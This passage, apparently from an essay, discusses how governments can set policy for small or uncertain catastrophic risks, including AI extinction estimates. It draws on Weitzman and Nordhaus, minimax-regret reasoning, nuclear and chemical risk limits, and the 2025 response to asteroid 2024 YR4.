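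The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions. One is that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as income approaches zero. He pointed out that people who accepted this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth, which nobody would do. He also argued that governments can learn as the climate changes and act before the worst happens. In his own climate model, catastrophe occurred only if the climate was highly sensitive to carbon dioxide, warming did severe damage, and governments failed to respond.

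Nordhaus is right that nobody should take the infinite answer literally, and Weitzman didn't. He suggested limiting the possible loss by estimating what people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, but the answer depends heavily on that limit. In the example, the total is 111 if income can't fall below a thousandth of today's, and 111,111 if it can fall to a millionth. Climate data can't settle which limit to use. Weitzman's argument resembles Pascal's Mugging, except that physical evidence supports the first few rows of his table. Those rows are a good reason to spend more on preventing severe warming than an average forecast would justify.

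### Policies for a range of probabilities

A government may not need a precise probability to choose a good policy. In the early 2000s, Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method in which analysts test each policy under thousands of possible futures and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar approach for AI, but add that the policies should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible.

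A reader's comment under their essay asks whether the policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. The difference can matter a lot. Suppose a laboratory accident could cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion, and a government can choose only one of two policies. Inspecting laboratories costs $2 billion, saves $3 billion by preventing ordinary accidents, and cuts the pandemic risk by a fifth. Banning the research costs $50 billion and cuts the risk by four-fifths. These are the net benefits:

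| Policy | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect laboratories | $1.2 billion | $101 billion |
| Ban the research | −$49.2 billion | $350 billion |

Only the inspections pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test. They are clearly better than doing nothing, whatever the risk. But choosing them over the ban costs $249 billion if the risk is 5%, while choosing the ban costs about $50 billion if the risk is 0.01%. A minister who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would therefore choose the ban.

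The two policies are equally good if the risk is 0.85%, so the minister only has to judge whether the risk is higher or lower than that. This is much easier than estimating the risk itself, although published estimates for AI fall on both sides of many such thresholds.

### Limits for nuclear and chemical risks

Regulators do use numerical limits for small risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. It also aims for less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive uses two limits for the yearly risk of death that an industry imposes on a member of the public:

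- Above 1 in 10,000, the risk is normally unacceptable.
- Below 1 in a million, it is low enough that regulators usually ask for nothing more.

Between the two, a company has to reduce the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about a 1 in 20,000 risk of death a year for each person. Under the British standard, companies would have to keep reducing a risk this large, which is about 50 times the level at which they could stop. The experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which the standard classes as unacceptable. The comparison is rough, because officials designed these limits for plants whose risks engineers can calculate. But regulators would ask a chemical works that posed the superforecasters' level of risk to reduce it, so it is hard to argue that 0.38% is too small to matter.

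The limits also get stricter as accidents get larger. Dutch guidelines for chemical sites allowed accidents that kill at least 10 people no more than once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill at least 100 no more than once in 10 million years. Ten times as many deaths therefore required a probability 100 times lower. Extending the rule to 8 billion deaths would give a limit of about 1 in 60 sextillion a year, and no safety analysis is reliable enough to show that a technology meets it.

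Lawmakers have sometimes refused to allow any threshold below which a risk can be ignored. In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to permit a dye called Orange No. 17, whose lifetime cancer risk it put at no more than 1 in 19 billion. Even if every American had used it, there would have been only about a 1% chance of a single death. In 1987 an appeals court ruled that the law banned any colouring that causes cancer in animals, however small the risk. Few people would defend that result, but setting a threshold for each chemical can allow too much risk in total. A person exposed to 1,000 chemicals, each with a risk of 1 in a million, faces a total risk of about 1 in 1,000.

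### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Space agencies had to respond to a changing probability in early 2025. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and it was soon found to have a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 40–90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten humanity.

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact (NASA) | Response |
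| --- | --- | --- |
| Early January | Well below 1% | Astronomers gave it priority for further observations |
| 29 January | 1.3% | The International Asteroid Warning Network issued a formal notice |
| Early February | 1–2% | A group of space agencies discussed the threat but recommended no mission |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Observations continued, and astronomers prepared to use the James Webb Space Telescope |
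| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA announced that the asteroid posed no significant threat |

The agencies had agreed in advance that a 1% chance of impact would trigger a notice for any object wider than about 10 metres, and that they would also consider a space mission if the object was wider than about 50 metres. They used these thresholds to decide when to do more, and didn't treat smaller chances as zero. Telescope time was cheap enough to justify observing an object with a much smaller chance of impact, whereas a spacecraft would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

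Astronomers were right to raise the estimate to 3.1%. Suppose they know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1 million km long, and the Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, is somewhere on that line. The chance of impact is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. Further observations usually shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops almost to zero. At 3.1%, astronomers should have expected about a 97% chance of such a drop.

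Officials could also trust the estimated probability of impact. NASA and the European Space Agency calculated the orbit separately, and at the peak their estimates were 3.1% and 2.8%. Neither estimate included the chance that somebody would deflect the asteroid, so nobody could cite that chance as a reason not to prepare a deflection. Another reader points out in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that probabilities of doom from AI have no such clear meaning, because making AI controllable is part of making it a useful product.

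The agencies were fortunate to get the answer when they did. By about April the asteroid was too faint for ground-based telescopes, and it would not be visible again until 2028. If the probability had still been 3% when it disappeared, governments would have had to either start work on a spacecraft they would probably never need or wait three years, which would have left only about four to build and launch one.
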